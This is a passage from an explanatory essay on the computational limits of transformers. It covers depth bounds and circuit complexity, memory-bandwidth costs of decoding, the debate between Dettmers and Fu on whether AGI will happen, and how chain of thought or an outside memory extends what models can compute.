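Chen and colleagues extended this argument to *L* layers. In their task, the prompt contains *L* lookup tables followed by a query, and the model has to use the tables in the reverse of the order in which they appear. The query also supplies an extra number for most of the lookups, which prevents earlier positions from computing parts of the chain in advance. In each layer, later positions can retrieve information from earlier ones, but the earlier positions cannot store what was requested, because their vectors never depend on later tokens. Each layer therefore lets the model complete only one more lookup.

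The theorem states that an *L*-layer model cannot solve this task if

*H* · *d* · *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* the length of the vectors within a head, *p* the number of bits per number, and *n* the length of the prompt. With one more layer, a model can solve the task even if its width grows only as a power of log *n*. A one-layer model can also solve it if it may write down the result of each lookup. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) adapts the proof to models in which some attention layers have a cheaper, recurrent form.

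The theorem proves, without any assumption about TC0, that a modest increase in width cannot always make up for missing depth. It has no direct bearing on models in use. For two layers, the right-hand side is *n* to the power 1/256. If *H* · *d* · *p* is about 18,000, as in Gemma 3 1B, the theorem would apply only to prompts of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tokens, and each further layer makes the required length vastly greater.

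The order of the tables is also part of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues show that the number of layers needed to follow the same chain grows only as log *L* in an encoder, an older type of transformer in which every position can draw on the whole text. An encoder can combine neighbouring tables in pairs, a method that also matters for the cups.

### How far a fixed number of layers reaches

A circuit can track five cups through 1,024 moves in ten rounds instead of 1,024 sequential steps. In the first round, it merges moves 1 and 2 into a single permutation, and at the same time merges moves 3 and 4, moves 5 and 6, and so on. That leaves 512 permutations. The second round leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. The method works because grouping does not affect the result, as long as the moves stay in order.

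Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this into a construction for transformers. They proved that 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers (the brackets mean rounding up) are enough to track five cups, or any other system with a fixed number of possible states, through *n* moves. For 1,024 moves, that is 45 layers.

They also tested whether transformers can learn the task. They trained models on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. The permutations came from a set of 60 permutations of five objects, which is as hard as the full set of 120. At each position, the model had to give the combined effect of all the permutations so far. For each model size, they recorded the furthest position at which the best model was right at least 95 percent of the time.

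In models with 6 to 24 layers, that position grew exponentially with depth. The fitted line gives about 310 moves for 24 layers. If the trend continues beyond the tested depths, 1,024 moves would take about 32 layers. So the trained models needed somewhat fewer layers than the construction.

Extra width helped much less. In six-layer models, each doubling of the width added about seven moves, and a model with vectors of 1,024 numbers reached about 30 moves. On that trend, a six-layer model would need vectors of about 2¹⁴⁸ numbers to reach 1,024 moves. This agrees with another of the paper's theorems, that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows as any power of *n*.

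The same doubling method works for graph connectivity. The model first marks every pair of points joined by a single link. It then marks every pair within two links of each other by finding a third point within one link of both, and later rounds extend the range to four links, then eight. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers for a network of *n* points, in a transformer where some heads can also draw on later positions. In practice, the length of the text would be the limit, because the method also needs *n*³ filler tokens to hold intermediate results. A text of a million tokens has room for a network of just under 100 points.

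The table gives the largest problems these constructions can handle in one pass. It also includes the figure for circuit evaluation that follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier method, which uses two layers for each level of the circuit. Better constructions may exist.

| Task | With 32 layers | With 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking five cups | 64 moves | 262,144 moves |
| Graph connectivity, ignoring the filler tokens | 128 points | 2.1 billion points |
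| Evaluating a circuit | 16 levels | 40 levels |

A few extra layers double the size of the cup or network problem that a transformer can solve. Current models have 60 to 100 layers, so even if TC0 differs from NC1, as conjectured, that alone does not prevent them from tracking cups through any text they are likely to process. They may still not learn to do so. Merrill and Sabharwal's models were trained only on this task, while a language model has to learn cup tracking along with many other skills and use the same layers for all of them.

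Circuit evaluation is different because each extra level of the circuit requires the same number of additional layers as the one before. Theorists expect no general shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal note that unless NC equals P, even depth that grows as a power of log *n* is not enough to solve P-complete problems. Their examples of such problems include deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent and whether a grammar given in the prompt can produce a given sentence.

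The doubling method fails on such problems because merging two steps does not give a step of the same size. Two permutations of five cups do combine into another permutation of five cups. But in Rule 110, the row of cells that Liu and colleagues use as an example, a cell's state after one step depends on three cells, after two steps on five, and after 1,000 steps on 2,001. A table covering every possible state of those 2,001 cells would need 2²⁰⁰¹ rows. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) makes the general point that any step-by-step computation is a chain of lookups, but that the tables may have to be exponentially larger than the working memory of the original computation.

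The theorems therefore support the argument against transformers best for P-complete problems. They give little support to the idea that a model cannot do a task that takes more steps than it has layers. Even for P-complete problems, they concern exact answers in the worst case, and many circuits are easy to evaluate. For example, if a circuit ends in an AND gate and one input to that gate is 0, the circuit outputs 0, however deep the rest of it is.

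### The parallelism trade-off

During training the whole text is available in advance, so the chips can compute each layer for all positions at once, as they do in prefill. This parallelism makes transformers practical to train, but it also limits their depth. A text of 100,000 tokens goes through a 60-layer network in 60 stages. A recurrent network needs at least 100,000 steps, but it can update a record of the cups at each one.

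Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism trade-off. They speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, the problem would affect every design that companies can train on huge amounts of text. They also suggest that the limit might help training by narrowing the range of functions a model could learn, though they had no evidence for this.

Their later results make the trade-off look milder for some tasks. Merging 1,024 moves takes ten rounds and merging a million takes twenty, which is still highly parallel, so a network could be deep enough for state tracking and connectivity and still train fast. The depth could come from more layers or from running the same layers repeatedly. But unless NC equals P, no architecture that processes long texts in a small number of parallel steps can solve every instance of a P-complete problem in a single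 pass.

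## The view that memory traffic is the limit

During decode, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again for every new token. Some critics consider this traffic a more serious obstacle to general intelligence than limited depth. They argue that most of the work computers do now is moving data, and that data movement will stop getting more efficient before models become capable enough.

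Simple arithmetic shows that decoding spends most of its time waiting for memory. The critics need further assumptions about chips, budgets and model design to show that this wait is a barrier to general intelligence and not just an expense.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations done for each byte moved from memory. The roofline model, which the computer scientists Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson introduced in 2009, uses it to work out the highest speed a program can reach on a given chip:

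speed = the smaller of *peak arithmetic speed* and *memory bandwidth* × *arithmetic intensity*

Bandwidth is the number of bytes memory can deliver per second. On a graph of speed against intensity, the formula gives a line that rises and then turns flat, like one side of a roof. A program on the rising part is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up. Programs on the flat part are compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

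Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do at most 989.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia quotes twice as much, but that figure assumes matrices in which half the entries are zero. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At these rates, a program has to do about 295 operations for each byte the memory delivers to keep the chip fully busy.

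### Reading 140 GB for every token

Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so the weights come to 140 GB. To generate one token for one user, the system has to read all of them once:

140 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 42 milliseconds

Memory traffic limits an H100 running a model with 70 billion parameters to about 24 tokens per second, or 42 milliseconds per token. Each token needs 140 billion operations, two per parameter, which the chip can do in 0.14 milliseconds. It does only one operation for each byte it reads from memory, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

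An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so this model needs at least two. Splitting the weights over more chips also saves time, because the chips read their shares in parallel. With eight chips, reading the weights takes 5.2 milliseconds, and exchanging results between the chips takes additional time.

Newer chips have faster memory. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) models a chip with HBM4, the newest stacked memory for AI chips, and an assumed bandwidth of 18 TB/s, which is a reasonable stand-in for a 2026 accelerator. This chip would read 140 GB of weights in 7.8 milliseconds and generate about 129 tokens per second. With 8-bit weights, it would read 70 GB in 3.9 milliseconds and do two operations per byte, but it would need 125 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Decoding for one user would therefore still be limited mainly by memory bandwidth.

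These times matter for the argument about depth because a model that reasons in writing gains depth only by generating tokens. At 42 milliseconds each, 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 70 minutes. A chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory would save almost none of that time.

### The size of the KV cache

Besides the weights, the chips have to read the KV cache for each new token. Its size follows from the design of the model, including the number of KV heads, which are the heads that store their own keys and values:

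bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, the keys and values for each token take up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. For a text of 100,000 tokens, they take up 33 GB, although the text itself would fit into less than half a megabyte.

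Reading a 33 GB cache from the H100's memory adds about 10 milliseconds to every token. At about 427,000 tokens, the cache is as large as the weights. Models of similar size can need quite different amounts of cache. By the same formula, Qwen-2.5-7B needs 56 KB per token and Mistral-7B needs 128 KB, mainly because Qwen has half as many KV heads. Looped transformers may need more cache for the same number of stored layers if each round keeps its own keys and values.

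### Why batching helps with the weights but not the cache

A company that serves many users can generate a token for each of them in the same pass. This is called batching. All the users need the same weights, so the chips read the weights once and use them for everyone. With *B* users, weights of *W* bytes and a cache of *K* bytes per user, the time for one pass is at least

(*W* + *B* × *K*) ÷ bandwidth

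For the computation that uses the weights, arithmetic intensity is proportional to the number of users, *B*. At 16 bits it equals *B*, so an H100 needs about 295 users to become compute-bound.

Users share the model's weights but not the cache, because each user has a different text. Attention in the 70-billion-parameter model has 64 query heads, and eight of them share each stored key and value. It therefore does about eight operations per byte of cache, whether the system serves one user or a thousand. The table shows how much data the system reads for each token it generates.

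| Users in the batch | Texts of 1,000 tokens | Texts of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 GB | 173 GB |
| 8 | 18 GB | 50 GB |
| 32 | 4.7 GB | 37 GB |
| 256 | 0.9 GB | 33 GB |

Batching 32 users cuts the memory traffic per token by a factor of 30 when texts are short, but no batch can cut it by more than a factor of about five when texts are long, because each user's 33 GB must still be read for every token.

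Large batches also need a lot of memory. The cache for thirty-two users with 100,000 tokens each takes 1.05 TB, and with the weights that fills 15 H100s. Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that memory capacity has limited the size of the models companies offer. Older Nvidia systems link eight chips with a total of 0.6 to 1.4 TB, while the newer NVL72 systems have 14 or 20 TB. On the older systems, a model has to stay small or become more expensive to use. Nesov expected OpenAI to keep the fairly small GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough of the newer systems, in mid to late 2026.

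Batching favours companies with many users, as the title of the LessWrong post *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* suggests. Running the same model for one person requires 140 GB of memory traffic per token, while a busy service needs only a small fraction of that per token, at least while conversations are short.

### Why faster memory does not give proportional speed

Davies and colleagues at Nvidia calculated how fast different chips could generate text if software added no delay. Their formula takes the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time, and adds the time chips spend waiting for one another. When several chips share a layer, each has only part of the result, so they must exchange data before continuing. The researchers assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips are involved.

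For Llama 3 405B, a dense model from Meta, the formula gives 86 tokens per second for one user on eight chips with 4 TB/s each. With 128 chips it gives 776, so sixteen times the bandwidth produces only nine times the speed. The model has 126 layers, so the exchanges add up to 0.57 milliseconds per token, which is over 40 percent of the total time with 128 chips. Even if the memory were infinitely fast, this arrangement could not generate more than about 1,760 tokens per second.

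The study also confirms that much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused even with batching. With 32 users, arithmetic intensity was about 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and about 90 for DeepSeek-V3, while the chip needs more than 560 to use that capacity fully. DeepSeek-V3 could become compute-bound, but only with large batches and short texts.

Raising the speed for each user also lowers the system's total output. On a 70-billion-parameter model with short texts, reducing each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second allowed a much larger batch and nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. Davies and colleagues conclude that coming memory technologies could give each user 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second on texts of 128,000 tokens. To reach 10,000 tokens per second, developers would need smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms.

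Real software can take much longer to generate a token than the minimum time, which is the size of the weights and cache divided by the memory bandwidth. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, with one user and texts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 81 percent of the speed that the memory allowed on the L4, a cheap chip with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, but only 27 percent on the H100. The H100's memory is eleven times as fast as the L4's, but the chip generated tokens only about four times as fast.

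Chen attributes the gap to launching kernels, the small programs that carry out each step on the chip. The computer's main processor launches them one at a time. On a slow chip, it does this while the memory is still busy, but on a fast chip the memory sits idle until the next kernel starts. To test this explanation, Chen used CUDA Graphs, which records the sequence of kernels once and then replays it. This made the H100 1.26 times as fast, but the L4 only 1.03 times as fast.

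This result fits Chen's explanation, but the launches account for only part of the gap. Removing them saved about a fifth of the H100's time, and a token still took 11.8 milliseconds, more than twice the minimum. Longer texts also lowered efficiency on the slow L4, where Mistral-7B reached 74 percent of the possible speed with 2,048 tokens but 35 percent with 16,384. Commercial serving systems already use CUDA Graphs on chips like the H100, so they probably waste less time than Chen's setup.

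### From a cost to a barrier

Memory traffic does not make any task impossible, because a model with slow memory generates the same tokens as one with fast memory, only later. To show that it is a barrier to general intelligence, one has to argue that it will grow until the models are too slow or too expensive for anyone to run.

Tim Dettmers makes that argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that let large models run on little memory. He starts from the premise that "computation is physical". Useful computation has to bring distant pieces of information together and then combine them. Smaller transistors make the combining easier, but moving data gets harder with distance. For example, a processor's small L1 cache and its larger L2 and L3 caches use the same technology, but the larger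 ones are slower because their data has further to travel. Memory already takes up most of the area of a modern chip. Dettmers thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10 quintillion operations per second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

He then argues that the usual ways around this limit are nearly exhausted. He considers the transformer "close to physically optimal" because it combines the simplest form of local computation, the feed-forward block, with the simplest way of collecting distant information, attention. He expects little from alternative architectures because they address the same problem. He thinks chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since added one-time improvements such as 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory. He expects better ways of linking chips within a rack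 to bring further gains until 2026 or 2027.

The last step in Dettmers's argument is that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose that each fixed improvement in a model takes ten times as much computation as the one before. While chips get cheaper at a matching rate, the cost of each improvement stays about the same. Once they stop getting cheaper, every further improvement costs ten times as much as the last, and after a few improvements no company or country can pay. Cost can therefore become a barrier without any theorem about what transformers can compute, much as a network a billion times wider is out of reach in practice.

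The argument is valid but incomplete, because Dettmers doesn't estimate how many more improvements separate current models from general intelligence. The barrier is real if the number is ten, but not if it is one or two. He also claims that the transformer is nearly optimal without quantifying how close it is. Faster chips alone do not refute him, since his claim is about performance per cost and he allows for better memory.

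His conclusion also depends partly on how he defines AGI. He says that true AGI would have to do physical work, and that robots learn too slowly because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. That may be true, but it has nothing to do with memory traffic, and a system could meet a definition based on cognitive tasks without doing physical work.

### The contrast with brains

Conventional computers keep memory and processor apart, so all data has to pass through the link between them. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. Brains have no such separation, since a synapse, the connection between two neurons, both stores the connection's strength and applies it to the signals that pass through.

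The energy saving is large. Fetching one byte from a separate memory chip takes at least about 10⁻¹¹ joules. If a brain had to fetch a connection strength this way for each of roughly 10¹⁴ signals per second, the fetching alone would use about 1,000 watts, whereas the whole brain runs on about 20 watts.

As a PhD student, Dettmers wrote in an online comment that this density of computation was the brain's main advantage and that silicon could not match it. He argued that a chip built like a brain would overheat, and that even with perfect cooling nobody could manufacture it, pointing to the difficulty of stacking even a few layers of memory. Stacked memory is now standard in AI chips and provides the H100's 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, but it sits next to the processor and does not store each weight where the chip uses it.

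Dettmers also argues that human brains could not be any larger, because a pregnant woman has to feed two of them and her gut could not supply enough energy. He thinks digital computers are close to a similar limit. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a brain is limited to the energy one body can get from food, while a data centre can draw millions of times as much power. The brain proves that general intelligence is possible at 20 watts, but we can't infer from this how much power a less efficient design would need.

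### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads kernel work at Together AI, answered Dettmers a week later in an essay, "Yes, AGI Can Happen". According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of the essay, Fu accepts that physical limits exist but thinks current systems are far from reaching them. Large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 percent of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and text generation often uses less than 10 percent. Fu expects large gains from designing software and hardware together and from training with 4-bit numbers.

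The two percentages mean different things. Training handles many tokens at once, like prefill, so its arithmetic intensity is high and better software could in principle make it up to five times faster. During decode, low use of the arithmetic units comes mostly from the memory bottleneck. By the roofline formula, an H100 that serves one user with 16-bit weights can use at most 0.3 percent of its arithmetic capacity, however good the kernels are. Only higher arithmetic intensity can raise that limit. Better software can still bring decode closer to the speed that memory allows, and Chen's 27 percent suggests that some systems could run at least three times faster.

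Gains like these are also finite, so they are limited evidence against Dettmers's argument. If each improvement in a model takes ten times the resources, a fivefold gain in efficiency is not enough for even one.

Fu's other main point is that models are a "lagging indicator". Developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had not yet affected the models people could use. An apparent plateau in models would therefore be weak evidence about what the hardware already installed can do. This answers one part of Dettmers's case, his suggestion that Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau.

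The two discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026) and agreed on much. Both thought that the effects of AI would depend on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it, and both recommended AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Fu said that agents were already good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he considers among the hardest programming work. If so, agents can help remove some of the waste that Fu describes.

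Dettmers writes in *dlab Open Source Week* (September 2026) that agents have cut research projects in his field from a year to weeks or even days. He still rejects the idea that the future belongs to whoever has the most GPUs. Faster research does not lower the price of memory, but it makes it easier to search for designs that need less of it. His argument about memory depends on there being few such designs left to find.

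### Designs that read less memory

Developers have already reduced the memory traffic needed to decode each token by shrinking the cache, shrinking the weights, and generating more tokens per read from memory.

The 70-billion-parameter example already includes one of them, grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. If each of the 64 heads had its own set, the cache would take 2.6 MB per token, and a text of 100,000 tokens would need 262 GB instead of 33 GB. Sharing also raises the arithmetic intensity of attention from one operation per byte to eight.

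The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shorter vector per layer. Totals from Davies and colleagues imply that a text of 128,000 tokens needs a cache of about 4.3 GB in DeepSeek-V3 and 31.5 GB in Llama 3 405B, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters. All 128 heads in DeepSeek-V3 use the same compressed vector, so attention does about 240 operations for each byte it reads at 16 bits. That is close to the 295 an H100 needs to stay fully busy, so long texts no longer have to leave the chip idle. Other models shrink the cache by replacing some attention layers with recurrent or convolutional ones.

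A mixture-of-experts model reduces memory traffic by reading the weights of only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so at 8 bits per parameter, generating a token for one user requires reading about 37 GB. The system still has to store all 671 GB. Davies and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 generates only 52 tokens per second on eight chips, which is a large underestimate for a single user. They appear to count all the weights as read for every token, which would explain the low figure.

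Batching helps less in a mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens go to different experts. DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of 256 experts for each token in each layer. If the choices were random, a batch of 32 tokens, one per user, would need about 163 experts, and each of those would serve only 1.6 tokens on average. In a dense model, the same batch uses each weight 32 times. In slides that Stanford University published, the computer architect John Hennessy makes the general point that a mixture of experts saves less time and money than the drop in active parameters suggests.

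Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB, and the minimum time per token that the H100's memory allows falls from 42 to 10 milliseconds. But the chip has to unpack the numbers before using them, and Chen found that this can cancel most of the gain. On the L4, Qwen-2.5-7B took 62.3 milliseconds per token at 16 bits. Three programs that run it with 4-bit weights took 59.4, 45.2 and 17.4 milliseconds. Only the last came near a fourfold speedup, because its kernels suited that chip. With that program, the L4 was about two thirds as fast as an H100 running the 16-bit model with CUDA Graphs.

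Dettmers, whose research helped establish 4-bit storage, thinks this approach has reached its limit. He expects any further step to save memory only by making computation less efficient, or the reverse.

### Several tokens from one reading

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own. With the right rule for accepting tokens, the output has exactly the same probability distribution as the large model's own.

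If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, and the draft has *k* tokens, one pass yields on average

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*) tokens

With *a* at 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this gives 3.4 tokens per pass. The 42 milliseconds of reading then come to about 12 per token, plus the time for the small model. One reading of the user's cache also serves all the drafted tokens, so the method helps with long texts, where batching does not. It requires extra arithmetic, some of it on tokens that the large model rejects. A batch big enough to keep the chip busy leaves no idle capacity for this extra work.

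### Moving memory closer to the arithmetic

Hardware designers can also put memory closer to the arithmetic units. SRAM, the memory inside a processor, is much faster than separate memory chips but takes up far more space per byte. The table covers the chips in Davies and colleagues' analysis and assumes the 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights. The last column gives the number of users at which a chip becomes compute-bound when their texts are short.

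| Type of memory | Bandwidth per chip | Capacity per chip | Chips needed for the weights | Users needed to keep the chip busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 4 TB/s | 96 GB | 1 | about 280 |
| HBM4 | 18 TB/s | 192 GB | 1 | about 63 |
| Stacked on the processor | 30 TB/s | 36 GB | 2 | about 38 |
| SRAM | 117 TB/s | 0.5 GB | 137 | about 5 |
| SRAM on a whole silicon wafer | 2,250 TB/s | 11 GB | 7 | about 6 |

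Storing the model in SRAM nearly removes the memory bottleneck, but the weights alone fill many chips, before any space is set aside for users' caches. Davies and colleagues found the two SRAM designs almost ten times less cost-effective than the others when each user needs only moderate speed. The SRAM designs suit people who will pay for very fast answers.

Some companies increase memory capacity instead. *Majestic Labs ditches the GPU to beat Nvidia's memory wall* (Dina, 2026) describes a server with Arm processor cores and up to 128 TB of LPDDR6, a cheaper kind of memory. The manufacturer claims that the server overcomes the memory bottleneck of Nvidia's systems. At 33 GB of cache per conversation, 128 TB has room for almost 3,900 conversations of 100,000 tokens. This capacity makes large batches possible, but the speed of each conversation still depends on how fast the processor can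 read that conversation's cache.

In-memory computing, in which the memory cells do the multiplication, would be the closest imitation of the brain. A commenter on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* expected engineers to need about a decade to settle on a technology, and perhaps another decade to mass-produce it.

Existing remedies can already make generation much faster. For one user and a short text, HBM4 cuts the reading time by a factor of 5.4, 4-bit weights by 4 and speculative decoding by about 3.4. Together they would cut the time per token from 42 milliseconds to about 0.6, and the time for 100,000 tokens of reasoning from 70 minutes to about one. Overheads like those Chen measured, the small model's own work and the growing cache would make the real time several times longer. Dettmers could fairly reply that each of these gains can be made only once. But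 they apply to models that companies already run, and a wait of a few minutes for a long chain of reasoning does not stand in the way of general intelligence.

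## The view that repeated passes and outside memory remove the limit

The TC0 theorems apply to a single forward pass. People who think limited depth is harmless argue that a model can carry out a procedure of any length over many passes if it writes down intermediate results or keeps them in an outside memory. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) defend a strong version of this view in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They prove that language models can in principle run any algorithm, and conclude that failures on reasoning tests do not come from inherent computational limits.

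The mathematics behind this view is solid, but it mostly shows that suitable models exist. It leaves open how much text they have to write and whether training can produce them.

### Tracking five cups with a written record

A model that can write can record the order of the cups after each move instead of combining the whole list of moves in one pass.

Suppose the cups start in the order ABCDE. The first move swaps places 1 and 2, the next swaps places 2 and 3, and the third swaps places 1 and 5. The model writes BACDE, then BCADE, then ECADB. To produce each order, attention fetches the previous order and the next move, and a feed-forward block looks up the result, so the thousandth move takes no more layers than the first. With 120 possible orders and 120 possible moves, a table of 14,400 entries covers every case.

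*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing out an intermediate result as resetting its depth to zero, because the next pass reads it at the bottom layer. A token's small capacity is enough here, since picking one of the 120 possible orders of five items takes only about 7 bits.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 percent, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With one, even shallow models did well. To test whether the chain helped only by giving the models more information during training, they trained other models to predict the same running results without reading them back. Those models failed, which suggests that the benefit comes from reading the results back. In another test, a one-layer model with a chain could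 square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime.

Their main theorem is that if a circuit with *T* gates solves a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it by writing *T* tokens, one for each gate's output. The vector that encodes a token's position also encodes the next gate's type and where its inputs are. Attention retrieves the inputs, and a feed-forward block computes the gate's output. For the circuit "(NOT *x*) AND *y*" with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate.

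With a chain, the depth of the circuit no longer matters. The single-pass method described earlier can evaluate 40 levels of a circuit with 80 layers, while a model that writes a chain can evaluate a thousand levels with a few layers. The model writes one token per gate, so a circuit with a million gates takes a million tokens. The theorem also allows a different model for each input length, because the position vectors contain the circuit's wiring.

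### What chains of different lengths can solve

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how what a model can compute depends on the number of tokens it may write before answering. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Adding up *n* numbers |
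| About log *n* | At most the problems that need log *n* bits of working memory | No known problem for which the chain helps |
| About *n* | At least everything a Turing machine can do in about *n* steps, including all regular languages | Tracking five cups |
| About *n*² | At least everything a Turing machine can do in about *n*² steps | Finding whether one-way links lead from one point to another |
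| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P | Evaluating a circuit |

A regular language is a set of texts that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading from left to right. The cup problem is an example, since the machine needs one state for each of the 120 orders.

A logarithmic chain adds little because a parallel circuit can check every possible chain at once. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log₂ *n* is about 10, and ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 different chains. The circuit computes the answer for each chain and keeps the answer from the one whose tokens all match what the model would have written. This requires more width, but the depth stays constant. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that transformers with logarithmic chains stay inside TC0 if they use a simple number format. By contrast, a chain of 1,000 yes-or-no tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰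 possible versions, which is far too many to check.

The strongest argument against transformers relies on P-complete problems, such as evaluating circuits. The result for P rebuts this argument, because a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve all of these problems.

The proof assumes modest changes to a standard transformer. Each attention head averages equally over the positions with the highest score, each position reads only the tokens before it, and the model can select part of a vector before normalizing it. The precision of the numbers also grows slowly with the length of the text.

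The length of a chain also limits which problems it can solve. An ordinary computer needs roughly *n*² + *t*² steps to simulate a model that reads *n* tokens and writes *t* more, because each pass goes through all the earlier tokens. A chain of about *n* tokens therefore cannot solve a problem that takes much more than *n*² steps on an ordinary computer. Some problems in P need *n*¹⁰ steps or more. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably infeasible.

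### Simulating a Turing machine one token at a time

The lower bounds in the table come from a method for simulating Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head at one of them, and a fixed number of internal states. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, and fixed rules determine the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left or right.

A transformer cannot overwrite earlier tokens, so it keeps a log instead of a tape. Each token records one step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Before it can write the next token, the model has to work out which symbol is now under the head. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it does so:

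1. Add up all the moves so far to get the position of the head.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes a 1 and moves right, then writes a 0 and moves left. The moves add up to +1 − 1 = 0, so the head is back at cell 0. It was last there at the first step, when the machine wrote a 1, so the model reads a 1. If the head has never visited a cell, the model reads the original input there or a blank. A feed-forward block then uses the machine's table to produce the next token.

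Finding an earlier visit to the same cell is hard because attention computes averages instead of sums. If the tape head is at cell 3, averaging its moves gives 3/10 after ten tokens but 3/20 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with 1 divided by the number of tokens. The two pairs here, (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05), point in the same direction. For a pair (*x*, *y*), the model forms the vector (*x*, *y*, −*x*, −*y*) and scales it to length 1. Both pairs then give the same vector, and the dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the cells match. Attention can therefore find every earlier visit to the cell, and a further term in the attention score picks out the latest.

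According to a 2026 result that Kolaitis and Sengupta list, an ordinary softmax transformer can simulate any Turing machine if the text can grow without limit and precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Each step of the machine takes one token.

Real models use number formats of a fixed size. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer with a fixed format can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. Part of the problem is rotary position encoding, a common method that represents positions as angles, which eventually repeat when precision is limited. Attention weights can also become so small that they round to zero.

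More precise numbers would not fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues show that a single symbol matters less as the text gets longer, as in Hahn's result for soft attention. In a model with *L* layers, changing one earlier symbol in a text of *n* tokens changes the output scores by at most a constant times (ln *n*)^(*L*−1)/*n*. The theorem requires one model to stay confident at every length, so it is compatible with the more optimistic results, which drop that requirement or use a new model for each length.

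### A fixed model with an outside memory

A deployed model also has a context window, the most text it can read at once. If the software always picks the most probable token, the text in the window determines the next token. The number of possible texts is finite, so the model on its own is a machine with a fixed number of states, as Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Every physical computer is finite too, but people can give it more storage without changing the processor. Scaffolding, software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools, stored notes or other copies of itself, can likewise add storage without changing the model.

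Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged, to a memory of named entries. A short program repeatedly fetches the next prompt from memory, fills in any stored values it refers to, runs the model, and stores any new values that the output assigns to named entries. One entry holds the next prompt, so the model's output also determines what happens next. The program uses only simple pattern matching and counting, so that the system's power cannot come from the program.

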